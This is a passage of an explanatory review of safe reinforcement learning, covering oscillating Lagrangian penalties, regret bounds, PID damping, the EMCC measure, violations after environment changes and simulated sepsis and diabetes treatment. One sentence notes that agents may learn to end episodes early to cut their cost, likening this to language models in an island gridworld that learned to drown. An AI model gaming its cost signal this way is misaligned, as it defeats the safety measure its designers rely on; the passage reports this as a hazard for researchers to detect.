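The method adds two *regularisation* terms to the problem. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, which stops it from jumping to extremes. The other makes the penalty lose a small share of its value at each update, so old errors gradually drop out of the total. Together they give the problem a single balance point, and the policy and penalty spiral into it instead of circling it.

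The balance point is slightly off target. If the robot's penalty lost 10% of its value at each update in the example above, the swings would shrink by about 5% per update, but the cost would settle at 30 instead of 25. At 30, the excess of 5 adds just enough to the penalty to replace what it loses. Müller and colleagues therefore use weaker regularisation for longer planned training runs.

The researchers tested the idea on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise an agent can satisfy the constraint easily and no oscillation occurs. The ordinary method kept breaking the constraint throughout, while the regularised method's swings died down and it settled on a safe policy. The ordinary method nevertheless looked better on weak regret. Changing its learning rate altered how fast it oscillated but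 not how far. The researchers chose the regularised method's settings by experiment, because with the settings from the proof the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

A sublinear bound on strong regret doesn't guarantee safety in every episode, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has been tried. The bound does guarantee that the share of episodes exceeding the limit by more than any chosen amount shrinks towards zero, whereas a weak-regret bound allows half of all episodes to be unsafe forever.

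### Tighter bounds since 2024

Müller and colleagues' bound grows as $K^{0.93}$, slightly slower than $K$. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, compare it with later results, including bounds by Kitamura and colleagues (2024), Stradi and colleagues (2025) and Zhu and colleagues (2025). The third column of the table, which ignores logarithmic factors, shows how much longer training has to last to halve the bound on the average violation per episode.

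| Method | Strong regret grows at most as | Training needed to halve the average | Guarantee for the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $K^{0.93}$ | 20,000 times as long | yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | $K^{6/7}$ | 128 times as long | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | $K^{1/2}$ | 4 times as long | no |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | nearly constant | twice as long | yes |

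These are worst-case limits, and actual violations can fall much faster.

Zuo and colleagues combine regularisation with a safety margin. The agent trains against a stricter limit than the real one, and the margin shrinks as the agent learns more about its environment. In the robot example, a training limit of 20 would make the cost settle at 25 instead of 30. The margin must not shrink faster than the errors it covers, because under strong regret a generous margin in one episode can't make up for an error in another.

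A nearly constant amount of violation can still be large, because the proof allows violations throughout an opening phase whose estimated length contains the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. For five-step episodes, that factor alone is about 2 million. The theoretical margin was far too cautious, so the researchers multiplied it by 0.00001 in their experiments, which used problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. With that change, violations stayed near zero while two earlier methods oscillated when the safety threshold was uncertain. Removing the regularisation brought back severe swings.

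Weaker measures are still in use. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (October 2026) bounds a "soft" violation, which sums all the terms and then replaces a negative total with zero. The agent that alternates between 50 and 0 would score zero. The paper separates the policies that the algorithm returns from those it executes with added random exploration. The bound for the executed policies is higher by an amount that depends on how much they explore.

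### Damping the penalty

Four years before Müller and colleagues' proof, Stooke and colleagues took an engineering approach to the problem. They replaced the integral controller with a *PID controller*, which adds two terms to the running total of past errors. The *proportional* term depends on the current excess, so it falls to zero as soon as the cost is back on the limit. The *derivative* term responds to a rising cost and can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

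In the robot example, adding 0.01 times the current excess to the penalty damps the cycle. The cost goes from 50 to 12.5, 6, 22, 33, 30 and 24, and then settles at 25, instead of returning to 50 after six updates. This correction leaves the final cost on target, unlike the leaking penalty, because the proportional term is zero when there is no excess.

Stooke and colleagues measured overshoot by adding up, across all training updates, the amount by which average episode cost exceeded the limit. This sum estimates strong regret from training data. With the ordinary method, they saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. They then compared that method with proportional control on four tasks, over a wide range of penalty learning rates. Proportional control reduced total overshoot on all four tasks unless the learning rate was very high. The size of the reduction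 depended on the task and on how badly tuned the ordinary method was. They plotted it for each task and setting but gave no overall percentage.

A very high learning rate also removed the oscillation without a PID controller, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Proportional control kept both the overshoot and the loss of reward low. But Müller and colleagues found that a higher learning rate only made the oscillation faster in their small problem, so tuning the learning rate is not a reliable fix.

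*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a TRPO-Lagrangian agent with PID control and one without it, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car drives to goals, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without. But the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without. Damping the average cost can therefore leave the extreme episodes as bad as before, or worse.

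### Oscillation in recent neural agents

The problem persists in current neural-network agents. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary penalty updates often made training unstable, and concluded that PID control "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it" because it depends heavily on its settings. Across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with ten seeds each, no method was consistently best, and methods that met the limit on average could still break it in individual runs.

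Those experiments used a single PID setting, with the derivative term switched off and a proportional coefficient of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional coefficients of 0.25 and 1. So the result is better evidence that a common setting is unreliable than that a well-tuned controller fails.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* tests a third kind of controller, which estimates how policy changes and noise disturb the cost and adjusts the penalty to compensate. It also starts with a lenient limit and gradually tightens it. The table gives the share of training episodes above the limit on a task where a racing car drives to goals.

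| Learning algorithm | Ordinary penalty | PID | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The new controller helps PPO and TRPO considerably, although results varied by 8 to 25 percentage points between runs. It makes little difference to TD3 and DDPG, which reuse stored experience.

A policy can have a high violation rate without oscillating. If its expected cost equals the limit and its episode costs scatter evenly around it, half of its episodes will exceed the limit. A lower average cost doesn't guarantee fewer violations either. When the same study tested finished policies with PID control on a simulated swimmer, the TRPO agent had a lower average cost than the PPO agent (21.3 against 22.4) but violated the limit more often (38% of the time against 28%).

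Other recent work uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a term to the training objective that grows with the square of the violation. Stooke and colleagues note that a squared term damps oscillation in much the same way as proportional control. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the technique steadied the penalty in agents that generate their actions with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network sets a separate penalty for each situation, and the augmented version broke constraints less often during training than the standard version.

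### The average policy and the policy that ships

Many proofs for Lagrangian methods apply to a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random at the start of each episode. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), for example, uses this policy in its analysis. The mixture's expected cost is the average of its members' costs:

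$$J(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k = d + \frac{R_{\text{weak}}(K)}{K}$$

If weak regret is zero, the mixture meets the limit exactly. For the agent that alternates between 50 and 0, the mixture has an expected cost of 25, although no single policy in it does. To deploy the mixture, the designer would have to store every policy from training and keep using the unsafe ones half the time.

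Designers usually deploy a single *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy saved at one point in training, and the guarantee for the mixture provides almost no information about that copy. If the designer stops training at a random point in the robot's six-update cycle and deploys the last policy, there is a one-in-three chance that its cost is 50. Over 1,000 deliveries, that policy would take about 50,000 unsafe actions, twice the limit. During training, the penalty would have corrected it within two updates, but the deployed policy is no longer updated. There is also a one-in-three chance that the cost is zero, in which case the robot may be too cautious to deliver much.

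Even a good bound on strong regret doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe. If only 100 of 10,000 training episodes used an unsafe policy, the last episode could still be one of them. Zuo and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer *last-iterate* guarantees, which apply to the policy at the end of training. Such guarantees can require many updates. When the values of all policies are known exactly, Müller and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows by a factor of about 1,000 each time the permitted error is halved. Zuo and colleagues' bound grows by a factor of about 16, and their final policy has no expected violation. Researchers are still working on these guarantees, as in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

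Both of those bounds rely on a finite list of states, so they don't cover the neural-network agents in Safety Gym. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should choose a checkpoint by its test results and deploy the best parameters found during training instead of the last ones. They also ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. A stricter limit lowers the centre of the swing but doesn't make the swing smaller. In the robot's cycle, training with a limit of 20 would lower the peak cost only from 50 to 45 if the swing stayed the same size.

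## Circle2D and changing environments: how unsafe actions cluster in time

The cycles of a Lagrangian method spread unsafe actions unevenly over many episodes. Unsafe actions can also cluster within a single episode, which can't be seen from the episode's total cost. Eckel and colleagues illustrate this with two paths through a task where an agent starts to the right of a grey circle and has to get as near as possible to its centre, but every step inside the circle has a cost of 1. The two paths have similar total costs. On one, the agent goes deep into the circle and takes 8 unsafe steps in a row. On the other, it moves in and out near the edge and never takes more than 3 in a row.

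Eckel and colleagues prefer the path along the edge for two reasons. They argue that a long violation does more harm than occasional ones, which is true of a motor that survives brief overloads but burns out in a long one. They also argue that the agent learns more at the edge, because steps on both sides show where the edge is.

### Computing the longest unsafe run

They call their measure the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. It uses *rollouts*, the batches of one or more episodes that an agent completes between policy updates. The calculation has five stages:

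1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues divide it into thirds and score each one separately.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. In each rollout, keep the highest of these fractions.
4. Discard all but the worst rollouts, for example the top 10%.
5. Average the fractions that remain.

If $d_\tau$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length, the score of a rollout $D$ is

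$$m_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau} ,$$

and EMCC is the average of $m_D$ over the worst rollouts in the chosen third. In episodes of 50 steps, a run of 8 scores 0.16 and a run of 3 scores 0.06.

The Car agent in the Safety Gym example met its target cost rate because a safer ending offset an unsafe start. Scoring each third separately prevents this. Unsafe starts are hard to avoid when an agent can't recognise danger in advance. Tomilin and colleagues found that every method they examined noticeably exceeded the limit during training on two CRAX navigation tasks, Point Push and Point Circle.

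### Cost rate and EMCC in opposite order

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on SafetyPointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the Point robot earns reward for driving in circles but has to stay within boundaries. The cost limit is 25 per episode. The table shows results for three of the algorithms, averaged over three seeds, with EMCC calculated from the worst 10% of rollouts.

| Method | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Final cost per episode |
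|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 75 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182 |
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 13 |

SAC-Lagrangian took about twice as many unsafe steps as TRPO-Lagrangian during training, but in shorter unbroken stretches. In the middle third of training, the longest unsafe stretch in TRPO-Lagrangian's worst rollouts averaged 77% of an episode, compared with 26% for SAC-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian is therefore safer by cost rate but more dangerous by EMCC. Both finished far above the cost limit, so a designer would deploy neither.

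Part of the gap in EMCC may come from rollout size. On this task, TRPO-Lagrangian completed 20 episodes per rollout and SAC-Lagrangian only one, so stage 3 took the maximum over 20 episodes for the first method and over a single episode for the second. Suppose 1 in 20 of a policy's episodes has an unsafe run covering 80% of its length, and the rest have one covering 10%. With one episode per rollout, half of the worst 10% of rollouts score 0.8 and half score 0.1, so EMCC is 0.45. With 20 episodes per rollout, about 64% of rollouts contain at least one bad episode, so the worst 10% all score 0.8 and EMCC is 0.8. The same behaviour therefore gets a different score depending on how often the algorithm updates its policy. Grouping SAC-Lagrangian's episodes into sets of 20 before taking the maximum would make the comparison fair.

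### Episodes that end early

EMCC divides by the length of the episode because episodes in some tasks can end early. In SafetyHopperVelocity, a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, and the episode stops if it falls over. Suppose one robot breaks the speed limit at every step and falls after 40 steps, while another stays up for 1,000 steps and speeds during 100 of them. Their costs per episode are 40 and 100, so the robot that always speeds looks safer on a plot of episode cost. If that robot learns to keep its balance, its cost can rise to 1,000 even though it speeds on the same fraction of steps as before.

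Eckel and colleagues found this effect in the first third of training. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a method whose penalty rises steeply near the cost limit, but its episodes were also much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. In the last third, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower EMCC, at 0.24 against 0.90. SAC-LB's final policy had a cost of 369 per episode.

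An agent may even learn to end its episodes early because this lowers its cost, much as the language models on the island gridworld learned to drown. Plotting episode length next to episode cost reveals this behavior. The cost rate also corrects for episode length.

Dividing by episode length can mislead when the harm depends on how long a single exposure lasts. The robot that speeds for 40 steps and falls scores 1.0, the worst possible value, while one that speeds for 500 steps in a row during a 1,000-step episode scores 0.5. A motor that overheats after 100 steps of overload would overheat only in the second robot, which has the better score. Here the longest run, measured in steps or seconds, is more useful than the fraction.

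### A low score on an unsafe path

Circle2D, a small benchmark by Eckel and colleagues, has four difficulty levels based on the task with the grey circle. A corridor on the left side of the forbidden zone leads to the best permitted position, so an agent that starts on the right has to go around the zone. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. At the easiest level the zone is solid, and at the others the agent can cut through it. The two hardest levels add more notches in the edge of the zone, where an agent can settle without finding the corridor.

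The hardest level provides good evidence for EMCC. CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Rollout size can't explain this gap, because CPO's score came from the worst of ten episodes per rollout and WCSAC's from a single episode, which would push CPO's score higher. In the final test WCSAC looked safer, with an average cost of 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO. WCSAC had settled on a safe policy, but some of its training episodes still contained long runs of unsafe actions.

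Results one level down show how EMCC can mislead. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in both the middle and last thirds, at 0.18. But it also had the highest cost rate, 0.21, and its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode, nearly twice the limit. The agent had learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Nine consecutive unsafe steps in a 50-step episode give 9/50 = 0.18, which is consistent with an agent that made the same illegal crossing every time. SAC-LB's final policy had a cost of zero on this level, but its EMCC of 0.57 was the worst of the five.

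Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. If EMCC is low and steady while the cost stays above the limit, the agent has probably stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

A single safe step also resets the count. If an agent repeats a pattern of four unsafe steps and one safe step throughout a 50-step episode, it takes 40 unsafe steps and scores 4/50 = 0.08. An agent that takes ten unsafe steps in a row and no others scores 0.20.

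EMCC also gives every unsafe step the same weight, whether it is just inside the zone or at its centre. Whether long runs of unsafe steps are worse than short ones depends on the hazard. For example, a delivery robot may record ten unsafe steps in a row by leaning on one parked car, which is less serious than hitting ten pedestrians in ten separate steps. EMCC therefore suits hazards that build up with exposure, such as heat or speeding, but is a poor measure of collisions.

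### Violations after a change

Unsafe actions can also cluster after the environment changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm must close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug that stands in the way. The task changes every 2 million steps, and the sequence runs twice. When the task changed from the tap to the button, CPO's cost jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again when the button task returned, so the agent had apparently forgotten how to protect the mug.

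A method called Safe EWC avoided these jumps. It discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered in earlier tasks and subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. Its total cost per task averaged about 25,000, compared with 69,000 for CPO, though these totals don't show when the mug tipped. Safe EWC also completed only 14% of its attempts, against 85% for CPO, and an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug.

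To measure the timing, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, counts violations relative to each change. Let $v_t$ be 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let the environment change at steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$. The early rate covers the 1,000 steps after each change, and the late rate covers steps 3,000 to 5,000:

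$$\text{early} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=\tau_k}^{\tau_k+999} v_t , \qquad \text{late} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{2000}\sum_{t=\tau_k+3000}^{\tau_k+4999} v_t .$$

The *peak rolling violation rate* is the highest average of $v_t$ over any 1,000 consecutive steps:

$$\text{peak} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=t-999}^{t} v_k .$$

If the changes are far apart and the rate of unsafe actions is 6% soon after a change but 1% later, the agent acts less safely after the change and then recovers. If the rate is 6% in both periods, it never recovers.

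Tomashevskiy tested the measures on a simulated car that merges into motorway traffic. The density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic changed during the run, and so did the noise in the car's observations. The proposed method forecasts how much conditions are about to change and compares the forecast with the size of changes the agent has recovered from. If the forecast is larger, the method can penalise risky actions in the reward, tighten a shield, or both. Each version trained for 20,000 steps with ten seeds, and the table gives means with 95% confidence intervals.

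| Version | Early rate | Peak rate | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 6.9% ± 0.7 | 8.4% ± 0.4 | 7.0% ± 0.5 |
| With penalty | 5.6% ± 2.2 | 4.2% ± 2.7 | 6.0% ± 0.5 |
| With shield | 5.1% ± 1.2 | 3.4% ± 1.7 | 3.1% ± 0.6 |
| With both | 4.4% ± 1.0 | 5.4% ± 1.0 | 4.0% ± 0.3 |

The version with both mechanisms has the lowest early rate, while the shield alone has the lowest peak and late rates. The intervals for the early rates of the three protected versions overlap widely, so the order of those rates is uncertain.

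These results are little evidence about recovery, because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step early window contained about 500 further changes. With changes this frequent, the early rate is close to the average over the whole run, and the late rate is close to the average excluding the first 3,000 steps. The early and late rates for DQN alone were nearly equal, which fits this explanation. The shielded car's rate may have dropped from 5.1% to 3.1% simply because the car became safer as training went on. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows contain additional changes and do not measure recovery from an isolated one. Even at the lowest chance of change tested, 1% per step, about ten changes would occur in every 1,000 steps.

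Two of the peak rates also conflict with the definitions. The early rate is an average over windows of 1,000 steps, and the peak is the maximum over all such windows, so the peak can't be lower. But with the penalty alone, the early rate is 5.6% and the peak is 4.2%, and with the shield alone, they are 5.1% and 3.4%. At least one column must not have been calculated as described, so these peaks are unreliable. The experiment also omits the return, so a car that avoided violations by never merging would get excellent results.

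A clearer test would leave at least 5,000 steps between changes, so that the early and late windows of one change end before the next begins. It could also report how long recovery takes. *CSPO* proposes measuring time-to-safety, the time an agent takes to get back within its cost limit, along with the reward it keeps while recovering. The reward would show whether a robot arm had become safe by abandoning the button task.

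### The worst thousand steps

A peak rate and an overall average measure different things, as agents A and B showed. If a car commits 400 violations in 20,000 steps, all within 1,000 steps after the first snowfall, its average rate is 2% and its peak rate is 40%. The average is enough for an insurer who pays a fixed sum per violation, but a safety driver who can handle only one emergency every 20 steps needs to know the peak. The window used to calculate the peak has to match the harm in question, because over 10,000 steps the same car's peak is only 4%.

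Chance alone also raises the peak above the average. If a car has an independent 2% risk of a violation at every step, a 1,000-step window contains 20 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The worst of 20 separate windows will typically contain about 28, a peak of 2.8% with no change in risk. Rolling windows raise the peak slightly more because they also cover every stretch in between. For DQN alone, which averages 6.9%, the same calculation gives a typical peak of about 8.4%. This matches the figure in the table, so that peak is no evidence that the violations came in bursts.

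A longer run has more windows, so its expected peak is higher even if the car is no more dangerous. Peaks are therefore comparable only between runs of the same length. Averages don't have this bias.

### Duration, peak and excess

Violation rates also ignore how far the agent goes beyond a limit. This is natural to measure in medicine, where doctors track quantities that vary continuously. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the intensive-care records of people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over 96 hours, the agent controls oxygen, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One safety rule is that blood lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, should stay below 4.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L).

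If $L(t)$ is the lactate level at hour $t$, their measures include

$$\text{duration} = \int_0^{96} \mathbf{1}\{L(t) \ge 4\}\,dt , \qquad \text{peak} = \max_t L(t) , \qquad \text{excess} = \int_0^{96} \max\big(0,\, L(t)-4\big)\,dt .$$

The duration is the number of hours at or above the limit, and the excess is the area between the lactate curve and the limit. Another reported measure, safe time, is the percentage of the 96 hours spent below the limit.

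Suppose a patient's lactate stays at 2 until hour 20, rises by 0.5 an hour to reach 7 at hour 30, falls at the same rate to 2 at hour 40, and remains there. It is above 4 from hour 24 to hour 36, so the measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 36 − 24 | 12 hours |
| Safe time | 84/96 | 87.5% |
| Peak | level at hour 30 | 7 mmol/L |
| Excess | ½ × 12 × 3 | 18 mmol/L × hours |

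A patient whose lactate stayed at 4.5 for 36 hours would have the same excess, with three times the duration and a much lower peak. For the patient in the table, the longest-run fraction in EMCC would be 12/96 = 0.125 whether the lactate peaked at 4.1 or at 14.

Measuring over continuous time also detects violations that the agent's cost signal does not record. During training, the agent incurs a cost for high lactate only when it makes a decision. Some of the agents choose how long to wait before their next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours. If such an agent treated this patient at hour 22 and next at hour 37, when the lactate was 3.0 and 3.5, the recorded cost for lactate would be zero, although the patient had spent 12 hours above the limit.

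Wang and colleagues compared fixed and flexible decision times on 70 simulated patients. Here are the results for TRPO-Lagrangian agents, each trained on the simulator of the patient it treated:

| Measure (mean ± standard deviation) | Fixed times | Flexible times |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (hours) | 2.41 ± 12.12 | 3.84 ± 13.21 |
| Peak (mmol/L) | 2.66 ± 2.40 | 2.54 ± 1.10 |
| Excess (mmol/L × hours) | 4.42 ± 23.64 | 4.02 ± 12.12 |

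Fixed times look safer than flexible times by duration, but less safe by peak and excess. The measures can therefore give conflicting results, but this is weak evidence about which schedule is better. The average excess under fixed times has a standard error of about 2.8, seven times the difference between the two schedules.

Most patients never exceeded the limit, and a few with high lactate at the start account for most of the variation. Under fixed times, two patients with 84 hours each above the limit would be enough to produce the average duration of 2.41 hours. The average peaks are both well below 4, so they don't show whether anyone exceeded the limit. The share of patients who ever exceeded it, and the duration and excess among those patients alone, would be more informative than averages over all 70. Patients who started above the limit need a separate row, because no agent can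 prevent a violation that began before its first decision.

Duration also depends on which limits the designer includes. In a second set of simulated patients, the agents had to keep average blood pressure between 65 and 80 millimetres of mercury, but safe time included all hours at or above 65, even those above 80. One agent's patients averaged 81, above the target range, and still had a safe time of 77%.

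## Simulated diabetes treatment: from the training patient to unseen patients

In the sepsis study, each TRPO-Lagrangian agent treated the simulated patient it had trained on. A hospital would want to use one trained agent on many new patients, whose bodies respond differently to the same dose. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated people with diabetes to measure how much less safe agents become when they treat new patients.

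### One patient for training, nine for the test

People with diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, or respond to it too weakly. Too much insulin is also dangerous because it can lower glucose enough to cause serious harm quickly. Every five minutes, the agent receives information such as the glucose sensor's reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin, food, both or neither.

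The simulator includes ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each patient can have type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one, which makes nine combinations of age group and condition. For each combination, Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms on patient 1 alone, with three seeds. They then froze the policies and tested them on patients 2 to 10. Training episodes last one day and test episodes last seven. The 5 million training steps amount to about 47 years of simulated time for one patient.

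Three of the algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, subtract a penalty for cost. CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. PCPO and CUP improve the reward and then move the policy back towards the cost limit. CPO and FOCOPS both solve the constrained problem, but FOCOPS uses simpler updates.

### Time in range and the risk index

The study reports clinical measures instead of the reward and cost used in training. *Time in range* is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Like safe time in the sepsis study, it ignores how far a patient strays outside the limits. The *risk index* takes this into account. If $G$ is the glucose level in mg/dL, the risk at each moment is

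$$r(G) = 10\,\Big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\Big]^2 ,$$

and the index is the average of $r$ over the test. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and just under 8 at both 70 and 180. It reaches about 22 at both 50 and 250, so being 20 below the lower limit counts as much as being 70 above the upper one.

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe treatment. The algorithms trained under a different constraint, a cost limit of 100 per one-day episode. By the study's cost formula, a patient whose glucose stayed at 229 mg/dL all day would be within that limit, with a total cost of about 99, but would have a time in range of zero and a risk index of about 18. Meeting the limit in training therefore doesn't guarantee good treatment even for the training patient, so treatment has to be checked separately with the clinical measures.

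### The gap and the level

The table gives averages over all age groups and types of diabetes.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
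| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

For seven of the eight algorithms, time in range falls by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points when they treat new patients instead of the training patient. All seven meet both clinical thresholds with the training patient and neither with new patients. Under CPO, time outside the range rises from about 3 hours a day to about 5.6 hours.

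PCPO has the smallest gap and by far the worst treatment. It never learned to treat its own training patient, so it could not do much worse on unseen ones. Kwon and colleagues classify it as a failure of training. Its tests took about 2 seconds to compute, compared with about 10 for the others, probably because many of its episodes ended early. The simulator ends an episode when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. Time in range wouldn't show these early endings because it is a share of the time recorded.

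The gap is misleading even among the other seven. TRPO-Lagrangian loses the least time in range but has the highest risk index of the seven on new patients. CUP loses the second most time in range but still has the highest on new patients, because it started higher.

Time in range on new patients isn't enough by itself either. A result of 75% could come from a policy that treats every patient moderately well, or from one that treats its training patient much better than others. A designer needs the gap between the training patient and new patients to distinguish these cases, because the first policy needs better training and the second needs more varied training.

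### What the gap measures

The change of patient and the longer episodes could both have made treatment worse. However, an appendix describes the training patient's results as also covering seven days. This suggests that the gap in the table comes from the change of patient alone, since any harm from longer episodes would be present in both columns. The study doesn't test episode length separately. One-day and seven-day results for both the training patient and the new patients would separate the two effects.

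The gap may also reflect how hard each patient is to treat. If patient 1 in each group has an unusually stable metabolism, even an agent trained on patient 5 would do worse with patient 5 than the original agent does with patient 1. Training a separate agent on each of the nine other patients would show how well an agent can treat them. The loss due to unfamiliarity is the difference between that performance and the transferred agent's.

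Training on a single patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues argue that it reflects the scarcity of patient data and forces the agent to learn general dynamics. The second reason is doubtful because this training doesn't reward a policy for working on other patients. With several training patients, a dose that suits only one of them would lower the average return.

Training on more varied environments may still leave an agent less safe in unseen ones. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained DQN on different numbers of small gridworlds, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. They then gave each agent a single attempt at layouts it had never seen. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, DQN walked into the lava in some of the new ones. Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable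 failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable one, whereas the share of solved layouts would have counted both the same way.

An average over patients can also hide the worst-affected people. CPO's average of 76.7% time in range could mean that all nine new patients in each group were close to that figure, or that seven did as well as the training patient while the other two were in range only about 40% of the time. The standard deviations in the paper describe variation between training runs, so a doctor would need each patient's results to tell these cases apart.

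The training curves would not have revealed problems with unseen patients. Kwon and colleagues plot reward and cost during training, but all the data come from one-day episodes with the training patients. The plots also average over age groups, so an algorithm that treated adults well and children badly could still produce a good curve.

### A shield added at deployment

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the frozen policies without retraining them. At each decision, the shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every available meal size, and predicts the glucose curve for each pair. It lowers the probability of any pair whose predicted curve falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and forces a rescue snack.

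The shield has to look well ahead because insulin acts slowly. Kenton and colleagues had a similar problem in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent commits to a jump several steps before it lands in lava. Averaging the outputs of several agents didn't significantly reduce these deaths, although it had helped in the gridworlds, where the dangerous move comes immediately before the harm.

The largest gains, which were not typical, were for type 2 diabetes with a pump. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range on new patients rose by 14 points to 93%, and CPO's by 13.5 points to 95%. Averaged over all three conditions, the gains were only about 9 and 8 points. In a separate test with the same two algorithms, they were 5.6 and 3.5 points, even though Kwon and colleagues tried four strengths of the shield and reported the best one for each algorithm.

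The separate test also included patients who don't follow every recommendation. When patients accepted only half of the recommendations, PPO-Lagrangian's time in range with the shield fell from 84% to 81%, which was still about 5 percentage points higher than without the shield.

For patients without a pump, some measures of safety improved while another got worse. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of a patient's glucose divided by its mean, so higher values indicate larger swings. This table shows how the shield changed three measures for four of the algorithms:

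| Algorithm, patients without a pump | Time in range (points) | Risk index | Coefficient of variation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +4.5 | −1.08 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +0.9 | −0.07 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +0.7 | −0.77 | +5.5 |
| CRPO | +11.8 | −2.52 | −7.3 |

All four algorithms improved time in range and risk index, but glucose became less steady under the first three. Kwon and colleagues think the likely cause is the rescue snacks, which raise glucose suddenly. The event rates fit this explanation. With PPO-Lagrangian, low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. A sudden rise is preferable to dangerously low glucose, but the added variability still matters because the study cites clinical evidence that large swings contribute to complications even when time in range is the same.

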